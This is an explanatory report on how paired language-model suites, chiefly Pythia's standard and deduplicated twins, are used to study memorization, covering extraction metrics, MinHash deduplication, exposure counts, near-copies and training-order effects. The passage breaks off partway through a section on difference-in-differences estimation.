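# What paired model suites reveal about memorization in language models

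## Memorization, deduplication and how a paired model suite is built

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Developers set the model's numerical weights by training it on a large corpus, often hundreds of billions of tokens and mostly from the web. Memorization is a model's ability to reproduce particular text, or the higher probability it assigns to that text, because the text was in its training data. Models need some memorization to recall facts, but it also creates risks. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) sorts these risks into copyright, privacy and test set contamination. A model may reproduce a protected book, reveal personal details, or do well on a test whose answers were in its corpus.

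Researchers use paired model suites to study such effects. They train two models with the same architecture and training recipe on corpora that differ in one intended respect. They then release both models, along with the data, its order and many checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in training. The best known suite is Pythia, which the non-profit research group EleutherAI released in 2023. EleutherAI trained every model size once on a standard corpus and once on a copy without near-duplicate documents.

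### Why one model is not enough

If a model receives the first lines of a software licence and completes the rest correctly, the output alone doesn't show why. The model may have memorized the licence after seeing it once in the training data, or after seeing it ten thousand times. The wording may also be so conventional that a model trained only on other licences would have produced it anyway.

Anyone can search an open corpus and count the copies of a sentence, which helps a little in explaining why a model memorized it. But the count alone isn't enough to tell whether the model memorized the sentence because training repeated it or because it is simple, since formulaic text tends to be both frequent and easy to predict. Wei and colleagues give this as an example of what is hard to determine from purely observational studies.

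One remedy is to give the same test to a model trained on a different corpus. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-Neo and GPT-2 on passages from the Pile. GPT-Neo was trained on the Pile, and GPT-2 on a different collection of web text. GPT-2 completed about 6 percent of the passages, against 40 percent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Most of what GPT-2 got right was number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases. The comparison gives a baseline for text that any model can guess, but a rough one, because GPT-2 differs from GPT-Neo in more than its exposure to those passages and because two collections of web text can overlap.

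What the comparison aims at is a counterfactual, meaning what the same training run would have produced had one thing, such as a single document, been different. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned this into a formula:

mem(x) = (average performance on x of models trained with x) − (average performance on x of models trained without x)

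Performance is the share of tokens in x that a model predicts correctly from the tokens before them. If models trained with a boilerplate notice predict 95 percent of its tokens and models trained without it predict 92 percent, the notice scores only 0.03, because models predict it almost as well without training on it. If the figures for a news report are 70 percent and 30 percent, it scores 0.40, although models predict it less accurately than the notice.

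The score in the formula depends on exactly what is removed from the second group's training data. If a corpus holds a thousand copies of a notice and the experimenter removes one, the models still train on the other 999 and the score stays near zero. Zhang and colleagues wanted this property because they were looking for rare text that a model could have learned from only one place. Testing whether repetition causes memorization requires changing the number of copies instead.

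The method also takes a lot of compute. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models per dataset, training each model on a random quarter of the documents, so any one document was in the training data of about 100 models and absent for about 300. This was feasible with models of about 112 million parameters (the adjustable weights) and about two million documents, but not with large models.

Even with unlimited money, an average over 400 runs describes a training recipe and not the particular model that somebody has released. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, make this distinction using the notation of potential outcomes from statistics. Let Y(x; g) be a model's performance on text x after training on it at step g, and Y(x; ∞) the performance the same model would have had without ever training on it. Memorization is the difference

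Y(x; g) − Y(x; ∞)

and for a text in the corpus only the first term exists as a measurement. The second has to come from somewhere else, such as comparable texts that the developers held out of training, or another model.

Training a twin, the other model in the pair, requires one additional run and gives an estimate of how well a model would have predicted a passage without training on it. If the twin trained without the passage predicts it just as well, the passage was easy to predict. The estimate is approximate, partly because the twins usually differ in many documents, so a gap on one passage may partly reflect the removal or addition of others. Two runs on identical data would also diverge a little if they started from different seeds, the random numbers that fix the starting weights and the shuffling of the data. With a single pair, it is impossible to tell how much of a small gap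 is due to chance.

### Measuring what a model has retained

The most common test of memorization is extraction. Carlini and colleagues define a string s as extractable with k tokens of context if s directly follows some k-token string in the training data and the model outputs s when given those k tokens. The model must use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. In their experiments, s was 50 tokens long. Researchers working with Pythia usually give the model 32 tokens and check whether it outputs the next 32.

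Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, add a graded version, the memorization score. It is the share of continuation tokens that match the original position by position:

score = (number of positions where the generated token equals the true token) ÷ (length of the continuation)

A sequence is extractable if its score is 1. In a small example that uses words instead of tokens, the corpus contains the sentence "The last ferry leaves the island at half past six every evening except on Sunday." The prompt is the first seven words, and the true continuation is the remaining eight. The table shows the scores for three possible outputs. Its last two columns give measures of approximate copying: the number of word edits needed to restore the original, and BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the output shares more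 runs of one to four words with the original, wherever they appear.

| Output | Extractable | Memorization score | Word edits | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| half past six every evening except on Sunday | yes | 8/8 = 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| half past nine every evening except on Monday | no | 6/8 = 0.75 | 2 | 0.41 |
| about half past six every evening except on | no | 0/8 = 0.00 | 2 | 0.84 |

The third output gives the correct time and nearly the whole sentence, but the extra word at the start shifts everything by one place, so the memorization score falls to zero. BLEU reverses the ranking of the two imperfect outputs. This is the argument for treating approximate reproduction as a separate category. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) uses a BLEU threshold of 0.75, set deliberately high so that the count is a reliable lower bound. Every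 inspected output above the threshold was a clear case of memorization, and so were some below it. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) compares BLEU with edit distance on passages from *Winnie the Pooh* and finds that they mostly agree, though each misses some near-copies that the other detects.

Raised likelihood is a weaker sign of memorization than either kind of reproduction, but it is more sensitive. Suppose the correct next token has a probability of 0.10 in a model that never trained on a passage and 0.30 in its twin that did, while another token has a probability of 0.40 in both. Greedy decoding picks the other token in both models, so it can't extract the passage from either, even though training on the passage tripled the correct token's probability. Lesci and colleagues measure this change with the log-likelihood,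 the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to each token of the text.

These measures differ in whether they require a counterfactual comparison. Anyone with one model and its corpus can test whether a sequence is extractable, but the model might have completed that sequence without training on it. Raised likelihood, by definition, requires a baseline likelihood for comparison. A count of extractable sequences is therefore evidence about memorization only when combined with an estimate of what a model that hadn't seen those sequences would do.

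The count also depends on the test. Biderman and colleagues check only the first 64 tokens of each 2,048-token training sequence in Pythia, leaving 97 percent of it untested, to save computation. Running a model over a text takes about a third of the computation of training on it, so testing the whole corpus at seven checkpoints would have taken more computation than the training did. The text before the prompt may also affect the count. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) keeps the prompt and continuation fixed and places a related document, an unrelated one or nothing before them to test whether the same sequences stay extractable.

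### Removing near-duplicates with MinHash

Deduplication is the removal of repeated or nearly repeated documents or passages from a corpus before training. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence about wedding designs more than 61,000 times in C4, a widely used corpus of web text that its makers had already deduplicated in a simpler way. A search for exact copies finds such a sentence, but it is less effective on pages made from a template, such as flight advertisements that differ only in their cities and dates.

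MinHash, a method that Andrei Broder published in 1997, finds near-duplicates without comparing every document with every other word by word. Two short sentences are enough to show how it works:

- A: the shop is closed on public holidays
- B: the shop is closed on national holidays

The procedure first cuts each text into overlapping groups of words. With groups of two words, A becomes "the shop", "shop is", "is closed", "closed on", "on public" and "public holidays". B has the same first four groups, then "on national" and "national holidays". The similarity of the two texts is their Jaccard index, which is the number of groups they share divided by the number of distinct groups across the two texts. Here the index is 4 ÷ 8, or 0.5.

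Computing this index for every pair in a corpus of millions of documents would take far too long, so MinHash estimates it from short signatures. A hash function turns each word group into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same group. MinHash applies several hash functions to each document's word groups and keeps only the smallest number from each function. The values below are invented and run from 1 to 8 for readability.

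| Word group | In | Hash 1 | Hash 2 | Hash 3 | Hash 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the shop | A and B | 5 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| shop is | A and B | 2 | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| is closed | A and B | 7 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| closed on | A and B | 4 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| on public | A | 3 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| public holidays | A | 8 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| on national | B | 6 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| national holidays | B | 1 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| **Smallest value in A** | | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
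| **Smallest value in B** | | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The signatures are (2, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2, 1). They agree in two of four places, which gives an estimate of 0.5. The method works because all eight groups are equally likely to receive the smallest number under a given hash function. The two minima agree exactly when the texts share that group, and the chance of this is the Jaccard index. Four hash functions happen to give the right answer here. In general, the error shrinks with the square root of their number, and it takes about 400 to bring the expected error down to 0.05.

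There remains the problem of finding similar signatures without checking every pair. Lee and colleagues use groups of five words and 9,000 hash functions, and divide each signature into 450 blocks of 20 numbers. Two documents become candidates if at least one whole block is identical. For documents with Jaccard index s the probability of this is

1 − (1 − s^20)^450

which comes to more than 99 percent at s = 0.8, about 30 percent at 0.7 and well under a tenth of a percent at 0.5. This steep curve is what makes the search affordable, since dissimilar pairs almost never need a closer look. For the candidates, Lee and colleagues compute the actual Jaccard index and then a similarity based on edit distance, and require more than 0.8 on each. Finally they link all matching documents into clusters. Two documents can end up in the same cluster through a third that resembles both.

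A Jaccard index threshold is stricter for short texts than for long ones. Changing one word of the seven-word example lowered the index to 0.5. In a 500-word document compared in groups of five words, changing one word lowers the index only to about 0.98, and it takes around seven changes spread through the text to push it below 0.87.

The comparison also covers whole documents, so a licence text or famous speech repeated across a thousand otherwise different pages survives, because those pages share too small a proportion of their word groups. Lee and colleagues have a separate procedure for such passages, which removes any exact repetition of 50 tokens or more. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) lists Pythia among the projects that used approximate, document-level deduplication, which can leave many copies of the same passage in the corpus.

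### How Pythia is built

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) designed the *Pythia* suite for experiments, making choices they expected to lower performance somewhat. Earlier model families were harder to use for this purpose because the GPT-Neo models differed from one another in data and data order, the corpus for Meta's OPT models was not public, and BLOOM's developers had handled training failures by rewinding and skipping the text where they occurred.

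Pythia models come in eight sizes: 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion, 1.4 billion, 2.8 billion, 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters. Their training data is the Pile, which EleutherAI describes as 825 gibibytes of English text from 22 sources, including academic papers, web pages, books, subtitles, program code and the Enron emails. Each size has two versions, for 16 models in all. The developers trained one version on the Pile as it is. For the other, they first removed near-duplicates using MinHash with a threshold of 0.87, which cut the corpus from 334 billion tokens to 207 billion.

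| | Standard models | Deduplicated models |
|---|---|---|
| Size of corpus | 334 billion tokens | 207 billion tokens |
| Tokens processed in training | about 300 billion | about 300 billion |
| Passes through the corpus | about 0.9 | about 1.45 |
| Training steps | 143,000 | 143,000 |
| Checkpoints per model | 154 | 154 |

A step is one update of the weights on one batch, and every batch holds 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens. The 154 checkpoints are the untrained model, ten early ones at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one at every thousandth step. EleutherAI also published the tokenized data and a script that rebuilds the batches in their original order, so a researcher can look up what any checkpoint had trained on. For instance, the checkpoint at step 5,000 had trained on only the first 5,000 batches, about 10.5 billion tokens.

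Within each copy, all eight sizes process the same data in the same order, so a difference between the 1-billion and the 12-billion model cannot come from one of them having been trained on a text earlier or more often. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect (2024)* relies on this fixed order when it makes causal claims about model size. "Size" here covers more than the number of parameters, though, because the larger models also have more layers and lower learning rates. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights, and the highest in the suite is about eight times the lowest.

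Only the eight model sizes within each copy of the suite can share a data order, because the deduplicated corpus lacks some 127 billion tokens that the standard one has. The phrase "seen in the exact same order" in the paper's summary therefore can't apply across all 16 models. At step 50,000, a standard model and its deduplicated twin are training on different documents.

The two sets of models also differ in how often they see the same text. The standard models stop before the end of the Pile, so they never see about a tenth of it. The deduplicated models finish their corpus at roughly step 99,000 and begin again, and Biderman and colleagues recommend that point for studying the effect of a second pass. If a document was in the Pile a hundred times, the standard model has seen it perhaps ninety times and the deduplicated model once or twice. If the document was there only once, the standard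 model has seen it at most once, which may be less often than the deduplicated model. The pair is well suited to studying the effects of heavy repetition. It is much less useful for testing whether a single exposure has an effect, because both models have usually seen the text at least once.

Biderman and colleagues trained each model once, so they also could not measure how much the results varied by chance. They estimated that 25 seeds would have cost about 10 million dollars in computing. EleutherAI has since released additional runs of some small models, including *pythia 160m seed1*, with a separate data order for each seed. The developers retrained the whole suite to remove inconsistencies in batch size and learning rate, and replaced the first version on March 31, 2023. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* raises doubts about whether one of the current models matches its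 label.

Two other open releases support the same research. OLMo, which the Allen Institute for AI first published in 2024, is a series of models with public training data, code and checkpoints. Hubble (2025) pairs standard models with perturbed ones, whose training corpus includes chosen texts inserted at random a known number of times.

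## Standard and deduplicated twins compared

### Deduplicated models before Pythia

Two years before Pythia, Lee and colleagues trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on three versions of the web corpus C4: the original, one without near-duplicate documents, and one without repeated passages of 50 tokens or more. Filtering near-duplicates with MinHash removed only about 3 percent of the documents, and filtering repeated passages removed only about 7 percent of the tokens. Each model trained for about two epochs, or full passes through its corpus.

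Each model generated 100,000 texts of up to 512 tokens without a prompt. A token counted as copied if it belonged to a run of 50 tokens that also occurs in the training data. After one epoch, copied tokens made up 1.926 percent of the output of the model trained on the original corpus. The share was 0.189 percent for the model trained without near-duplicate documents and 0.138 percent for the one trained without repeated passages, both less than a tenth of the original model's share.

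After a second epoch, copying fell to 1.571 percent in the original model and rose to 0.264 and 0.168 percent in the deduplicated ones. Removing near-duplicate documents now reduced copying about sixfold, down from about tenfold after one epoch. This is relevant to Pythia, where only the deduplicated models begin a second pass. Lee and colleagues trained one model of this size per corpus, so some of the change may be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a sixfold gap.

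Lee and colleagues also gave the models the first 32 tokens of training documents. When the document had near-duplicates in the corpus, the original model closely reproduced the true continuation more than 40 percent of the time. The deduplicated models did so less often, but they still copied more from these documents than from documents that had always been unique. Lee and colleagues took this as a sign that the filters should be stricter. The difference may also arise because frequently copied text is often easier to predict.

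### How memorization grows with the number of copies

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, measured how the number of copies of a sequence in the training data affects how often models regenerate it. They sampled text from models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and searched it for 100-character sequences from the training data. On average, a sequence with ten copies appeared about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one, whereas a model that exactly matched the frequencies in its corpus would produce it only ten times as often. Sequences with a single copy hardly ever appeared.

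Carlini and colleagues found a similar trend when they prompted GPT-Neo with text from the Pile. They grouped passages by number of copies, from 2 to 900, and tested 1,000 passages per group. The share of extractable passages rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 10 copies to 100 added about as much as going from 2 to 20. With 150 tokens of context, the 2.7-billion-parameter model completed 53.6 percent of the passages that had 100 copies.

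Neither result separates the effect of repetition from the effect of simple text. Carlini and colleagues had this problem with T5, a family of models that fill in missing words. T5 memorized sequences with 138 to 158 copies more often than sequences with 159 to 196 copies, and the difference was too large to be chance. They found that the sequences with fewer copies consisted mainly of blank space, which is easy to predict.

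Training on a deduplicated corpus avoids this problem. Both groups also tested the C4 models that Lee and colleagues trained. The table compares the original model with the one trained without repeated passages.

| Test | Tested by | Original | Deduplicated | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt, share of tokens copied, one epoch | Lee and colleagues | 1.926% | 0.138% | 14 times |
| No prompt, share of tokens copied, two epochs | Lee and colleagues | 1.571% | 0.168% | 9 times |
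| No prompt, distinct 400-character training sequences in a million samples | Kandpal and colleagues | 1,427,212 | 68,090 | 21 times |
| Prompt from training data, sequences with fewer than 35 copies in C4 | Carlini and colleagues | 3.6% | 1.2% | 3 times |

The figures come from three papers but all describe the same pair of models, so they are not independent confirmations of the effect. They do show how much the effect depends on the test. Without a prompt, a model mostly reproduces texts that had very many copies, which are the ones deduplication affects most. A prompt taken from the training data can also bring out text that the model would rarely produce unprompted, and with such prompts the reduction is only threefold. For sequences with more than about 100 copies in the original C4, Carlini and colleagues found no benefit. They hypothesize that filters working on hundreds of gigabytes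 of text inevitably miss some duplicates.

### The Pythia result

With Pythia, researchers could repeat the comparison at eight model sizes. In Biderman and colleagues' 32-token extraction test, the standard 12-billion-parameter model memorized 1.62 percent of its training sequences, or about 2.4 million out of 146 million. The deduplicated models memorized only slightly less. Biderman and colleagues suggested that training on the deduplicated corpus for about one and a half epochs may have offset the benefit of removing duplicates.

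Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, measured approximate copying using the BLEU threshold of 0.75. Counting approximate as well as exact copies raised the amount of memorization found in GPT-Neo by up to a factor of two. They also tested both versions of Pythia and found more approximate memorization than in GPT-Neo, even though GPT-Neo and the standard Pythia models trained on the same corpus. This suggests that the training recipe matters as well as the data, which is a reason to keep the recipe fixed within a pair. They plotted standard and deduplicated Pythia separately but drew no conclusion about the gap between them.

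### Counting exposures

An exposure is one occasion on which a model trains on a given text. The published sizes of the two corpora are enough to estimate how many exposures a text receives in each version of Pythia:

exposures = copies in the corpus × tokens processed in training ÷ tokens in the corpus

Biderman and colleagues report that each model trains on 299.9 billion tokens, drawn from a standard dataset of 334 billion or a deduplicated one of 207 billion. A text with one copy therefore appears in training an average of 0.90 times (299.9 ÷ 334) for the standard models and 1.45 times (299.9 ÷ 207) for the deduplicated ones.

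The table below was calculated from these totals for this report and does not come from the Pythia papers. This assumes that shuffling spreads copies evenly through the corpus and that the filter leaves exactly one copy of each text. The two right-hand columns show values near step 98,700, just before the deduplicated models begin their second epoch. By then every model has processed about 207 billion tokens, or 0.62 of a pass through the standard corpus.

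| Copies in the standard corpus | Standard, end of training | Deduplicated, end of training | Standard, step 98,700 | Deduplicated, step 98,700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.45 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.45 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 1.45 | 6.2 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 90 | 1.45 | 62 | 1.00 |

These are averages, so a value of 0.90 means that the standard model has trained once on 90 percent of such texts and never on the rest. A value of 1.45 means that the deduplicated model has trained twice on 45 percent of its texts and once on the others.

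A text with one copy gets about 60 percent more exposures in the deduplicated model than in the standard one. Exposures would be equal at 334 ÷ 207, or about 1.6 copies, so a text with two copies gets slightly more exposures in the standard model. Deduplication therefore reduces exposure to duplicated texts and increases exposure to unique ones, and these changes partly cancel out in a total count of memorized sequences.

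Comparing the models at step 98,700 leaves these ratios unchanged, because both models' exposures shrink by the same proportion, but it ensures that the deduplicated model has not yet trained on any document twice, apart from duplicates the filter missed. The nearest earlier checkpoint is at step 98,000, when the deduplicated model has processed 99 percent of its corpus.

The extra exposures probably explain only part of the small gap. Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of epochs roughly tripled how often a model regenerated a sequence, regardless of how many copies it had. At that rate, 60 percent more exposures would about double how often a model regenerates single-copy text, but that frequency is very low to begin with. The C4 models also kept most of their advantage after a second epoch, which is more repetition than the deduplicated Pythia models had.

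The calculation also simplifies by treating a second epoch as equivalent to a second copy. If ten copies multiply regeneration by 1,000, a steady trend would imply a factor of about eight for each doubling of copies, compared with three for each doubling of epochs. Some of this difference is expected, because an extra copy makes a text a larger part of the corpus, whereas an extra epoch repeats everything equally. The number of copies may also be a proxy for other properties of the text, as it was with T5.

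### Other differences within a pair

Biderman and colleagues scored each model on its own corpus, so the two percentages describe different sets of sequences and can differ even if both models reproduce the same texts. Suppose a standard corpus has 1,000 sequences, 20 of which are copies of one licence, and the model can complete the licence and ten other sequences. Its score is 30 ÷ 1,000, or 3 percent. Deduplication removes 19 copies of the licence and leaves 981 sequences. If the deduplicated model can complete the same eleven texts, its score is 11 ÷ 981, or about 1.1 percent, which is almost two thirds lower.

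This effect makes deduplication look more effective than it is, so the slight reduction in the Pythia results may overstate the change in what the models can reproduce. To avoid this, researchers could test both twins on the same fixed list of passages and report the results by how many times each passage appears in the standard corpus.

Predictable text also narrows the relative gap between twins. Carlini and colleagues gave models the first 950 tokens of random 1,000-token passages from the Pile. A 6-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile correctly completed 7 percent of the passages, while the largest GPT-2 model, which was not trained on the Pile, completed 2 percent. Sequences that a model can complete without having trained on them add to the count for both twins, and deduplication has little effect on them.

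The Pythia twins also differ more in their training data than the C4 models do. Near-duplicate removal cut the Pile by 38 percent, compared with a few percent for C4. The Pile includes some sources more than once to give them more weight. Deduplication undoes at least part of this weighting, so it changes the mix of subjects and styles as well as the number of copies. The order of the data also differs, and with only one run per corpus, its effect can't be separated from that of deduplication. It is also uncertain whether the released files for the 2.8-billion-parameter models match their labels.

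### Near-copies that the filter misses

Deduplication can leave many slightly different versions of a text, not just the single copy assumed in the exposure table. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, tested whether such versions reinforce one another in a model's memory. They generated 100 artificial passages of 100 tokens and inserted each passage, along with nine altered versions, into one of 100 public-domain books. In each altered version, they replaced a set number of randomly chosen tokens. They then trained an existing 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books for one epoch.

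Their test was membership inference, deciding from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. They divided the trained model's prediction error by another model's for each original passage and for 100 similar passages left out of training. The result is an AUC, the probability that this ratio correctly ranks a random inserted passage above a random omitted one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

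| What the model trained on | AUC |
|---|---|
| One copy of the passage | 0.59 |
| The passage and nine versions with 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 |
| The passage and nine versions with 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |

Nine versions of a passage, each with four tokens replaced, made the original nearly as easy to detect as nine exact copies did. Even versions with about a third of their tokens replaced made it easier to detect. Spacing the replacements evenly instead of randomly gave similar results for up to eight replacements. With four evenly spaced replacements, the versions typically did not share an unbroken run of 50 tokens, so a filter that looks for such runs would not remove them.

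Near-copies are common in the Pile. Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30 percent of sequences with exact duplicates also had at least one version differing by no more than four tokens, and 10 percent had as many near-copies as exact ones. A count of exact copies therefore often understates how much repetition a model has trained on. Pythia's document-level filter can leave both kinds of copy in the data.

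Near-copies left behind by deduplication may be a large part of why the Pythia twins are so similar. If a passage has one exact copy left after deduplication but also thirty near-copies, its effective number of exposures could be much closer to 30 than to 1.45. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because it continued training a finished model and measured detection, which is more sensitive than extraction. Nobody has yet shown how many of the sequences memorized by the deduplicated Pythia models have near-copies in their corpus. Hubble avoids some of this uncertainty because its copy counts are known.

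### The cost of repetition for general performance

Deduplication could be worthwhile even with little effect on memorization if it made models better at other tasks, and the C4 models gave some reason to expect this. Lee and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Deduplication did not raise perplexity on text without duplicates, and removing repeated passages from the training data lowered it by almost 3 points on Wikipedia articles. For comparison, perplexity varied by about 1 point among smaller models trained with different random seeds.

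Biderman and colleagues tested the Pythia models on eight common benchmarks and found no clear benefit from deduplication and no evidence that the second epoch did harm. They suggested that the sources the Pile repeats on purpose may not behave like accidental duplicates, or that earlier gains from deduplication may have reflected the poor quality of the corpora involved.

To test the effect of repeated data, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models on 100 billion tokens each. In their main experiments, 90 percent of the tokens were unique and the other 10 percent came from a small set of repeated text. They varied the size of this set, and with it the number of repeats. Performance suffered little when a large set was repeated a few times or a tiny set very many times, and suffered most in between. With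 0.1 percent of the data repeated 100 times, an 800-million-parameter model performed about as well as one of half the size or less.

Hernandez and colleagues suspect that a repeated set of intermediate size is small enough for the model to memorize but large enough that doing so takes up much of its capacity. Repetition most damaged the models' ability to copy from earlier in the same text, which they tested with the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book repeated eleven times. When only 3 percent of the training tokens came from repeated text, the most harmful number of repeats made models perform on this test like models a third of their size, but it raised their general prediction error by no more than a 15 percent reduction in size would. They also found damage to induction heads, parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help copy what came after it.

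Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeated the experiment with amounts of training data matched to model size. They again used 10 percent repeated tokens, with models of 34 to 344 million parameters. To express the damage as wasted computation, they first fitted a curve to models trained without repetition:

L(C) = 2.365 + 664,700 × C^(−0.317)

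The curve relates prediction error on new text (L) to the number of arithmetic operations in training (C) for models trained without repetition. For any model trained with repetition, it shows how much computation would have reached the same error without repetition. The 344-million-parameter model did worst at around 150 repeats. Its error was less than 3 percent higher than the curve predicts, but because error falls so slowly with more computation, this was equivalent to a one-third reduction in training computation. For the smallest model, the corresponding reduction was 19 percent.

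Larger models reached their worst point at fewer repeats. The fitted relationship is

worst number of repeats = 2.31 × 10^10 × N^(−0.96)

where N is the number of parameters. It gives about five repeats for a 12-billion-parameter model, although such a model is 35 times larger than any in the experiment. Chudnovsky and colleagues warn against reading the formula as an exact prediction for very large models, and they regard the peak at an intermediate number of repeats as more certain than the exact percentages of wasted computation. They reproduced a similar peak in a simple linear regression with duplicated data points, which suggests that it isn't specific to language models.

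Neither experiment predicts how much the Pythia models should gain from deduplication, because the Pile mixes texts with very different numbers of copies. But they show that the effect of removing duplicates on performance can range from negligible to large, depending on how often each text was repeated. Chudnovsky and colleagues also cite earlier work in which repeating a whole corpus, rather than only some of its texts, barely hurt performance for up to about four epochs. This fits the finding that a partial second pass did not harm the deduplicated Pythia models.

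Language models sometimes get stuck repeating a word or phrase, and one theory attributes this to repetition in the training data. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared the two 410-million-parameter Pythia models by starting each from two random tokens and repeatedly adding the most probable next token, given only the latest two. The standard model ended up repeating a single token forever from 44 of 96 starting pairs, and the deduplicated model from 41. In both models the most common end point was the line break. A GPT-Neo model of 125 million parameters, also trained on the Pile, got stuck in this way from only 5 of the 96 pairs.

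Vera Zúñiga gives two reasons why the similarity of the twins is weak evidence against the theory. The deduplicated model trained for about 1.45 epochs, which restored some of the repetition that deduplication had removed. Also, Hernandez and colleagues found that the damage was concentrated in a certain range of repeats, so the theory would predict no difference if the duplicates in the Pile mostly fall outside that range. The test is also far from ordinary use, because the model has only two tokens of context. In a companion study, adding nine tokens of context changed the results substantially.

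## What the random order of training data shows

The Pythia twins differ in the order of their training data as well as its content, which makes the gap between them harder to interpret. But because EleutherAI shuffled each corpus and published the resulting order, researchers can use a single model to test whether a text's position in training affects how well the model memorizes it.

### A natural experiment inside one training run

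In a natural experiment, chance rather than a researcher decides who or what receives a treatment. The Pythia developers shuffled the documents before training, so chance decided whether a model trained on a particular news report at step 500 or at step 140,000.

Because the training data is in random order, text in batch 500 is no simpler on average than text in batch 140,000. If the finished model predicts text from one batch better than text from the other, the cause is either position in the training order or chance, and researchers can calculate how large a difference to expect from chance alone. It is harder to isolate the effect of the number of copies, because text with many copies is often simple too.

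The random order also provides a control group at every checkpoint. At step 50,000, a model has trained on the first 50,000 batches and none of the later ones, and both groups are random samples of the same corpus. If the model predicts the earlier batches better, that is evidence that training on them made the difference. This comparison doesn't require a second training run.

However, when a text appears late in training, the model is already more capable, the learning rate is lower, and fewer updates follow that could overwrite what the model learned from it. Shuffling the data can show that position matters, but not which of these differences is responsible. Position also means little for duplicated text. If a licence has a hundred copies, they are spread throughout training, so the licence is neither early nor late.

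### Counting memorized sequences by position

Biderman and colleagues used the shuffle to test a prediction about transformers, the type of neural network behind Pythia and most other language models. Several of them thought of a transformer as adding new information to a shared internal representation and then reworking that representation. On this view, a model should memorize more of the text it sees late in training, because it has had less time to absorb that text into its general knowledge. If so, developers could protect sensitive text by placing it early in training.

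They ran the 32-token extraction test on the first 64 tokens of every training sequence, in training order, and counted the memorized sequences in each group of 512. If position has no effect and each sequence is memorized or not independently of the others, these counts should follow a Poisson distribution. The probability of finding k memorized sequences in a group is then

P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) ÷ k!

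where λ is the average count. The standard 12-billion-parameter model memorized 1.62 percent of its sequences, which gives an average of 8.3 per group. About 97 percent of groups should then contain between 3 and 14.

Biderman and colleagues compared the observed and expected counts in a quantile-quantile plot, which sorts both sets of numbers from lowest to highest and pairs them off. If the distributions match, the points form a diagonal line. The counts for both 12-billion-parameter models fit this line extremely well. The researchers concluded that order has little effect on memorization, and that developers can't keep a model from memorizing a text simply by placing it at the beginning or end of training.

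Biderman and colleagues still recommended placing sensitive text at the beginning, so that developers could check early whether the model had memorized it. In their paper on predicting memorization, they found that such a check misses many memorized sequences. Among the first 23 million sequences, only half of those that the finished 12-billion-parameter model memorized were extractable at the first checkpoint after it had trained on them.

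The quantile-quantile plot is a weak test for a gradual trend, because sorting the counts discards their original order. If the rate of memorization rose steadily during training, from 10 percent below average to 10 percent above it, the variance of the counts would be about 8.5 instead of 8.3, and the plot would look almost the same.

Comparing the totals for the first and second halves of training would be far more sensitive. With about 2.4 million memorized sequences, chance alone should make the halves differ by only about 0.1 percent, while the steady rise in the example would make them differ by about 10 percent. Biderman and colleagues say that roughly the same number of memorized sequences lies between any two checkpoints, which rules out a large trend but not one of a few percent.

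A trend could also be hard to see because so much extractable text has many copies. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* classifies most sequences that the deduplicated models memorized as having at least six copies. In the 12-billion-parameter model, only 11.34 percent of memorized sequences had fewer copies and didn't follow a simple template, such as a number sequence or a repeated phrase. Position can hardly matter for templates, because a model can complete them without having trained on that exact text. If a late position raised the number of memorized sequences in the 11.34 percent group by 20 percent and changed nothing else, the total would rise by only about 2 percent.

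### Estimating the effect with difference-in-differences

Lesci and colleagues used the same random order but measured likelihood instead of extraction. Their causal definition of memorization depends on how the model would have performed without training on a text, which nobody can observe for an individual text. The average over a group of texts is easier to estimate, because other texts can stand in for the group. Lesci and colleagues therefore define expected memorization for a whole batch:

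τ(g, c) = average over the texts x in batch g of [Y_c(x; g) − Y_c(x; ∞)]

As before, g is the step at which the model trained on the texts, or ∞ if it never did. Y_c is the model's performance at checkpoint c.

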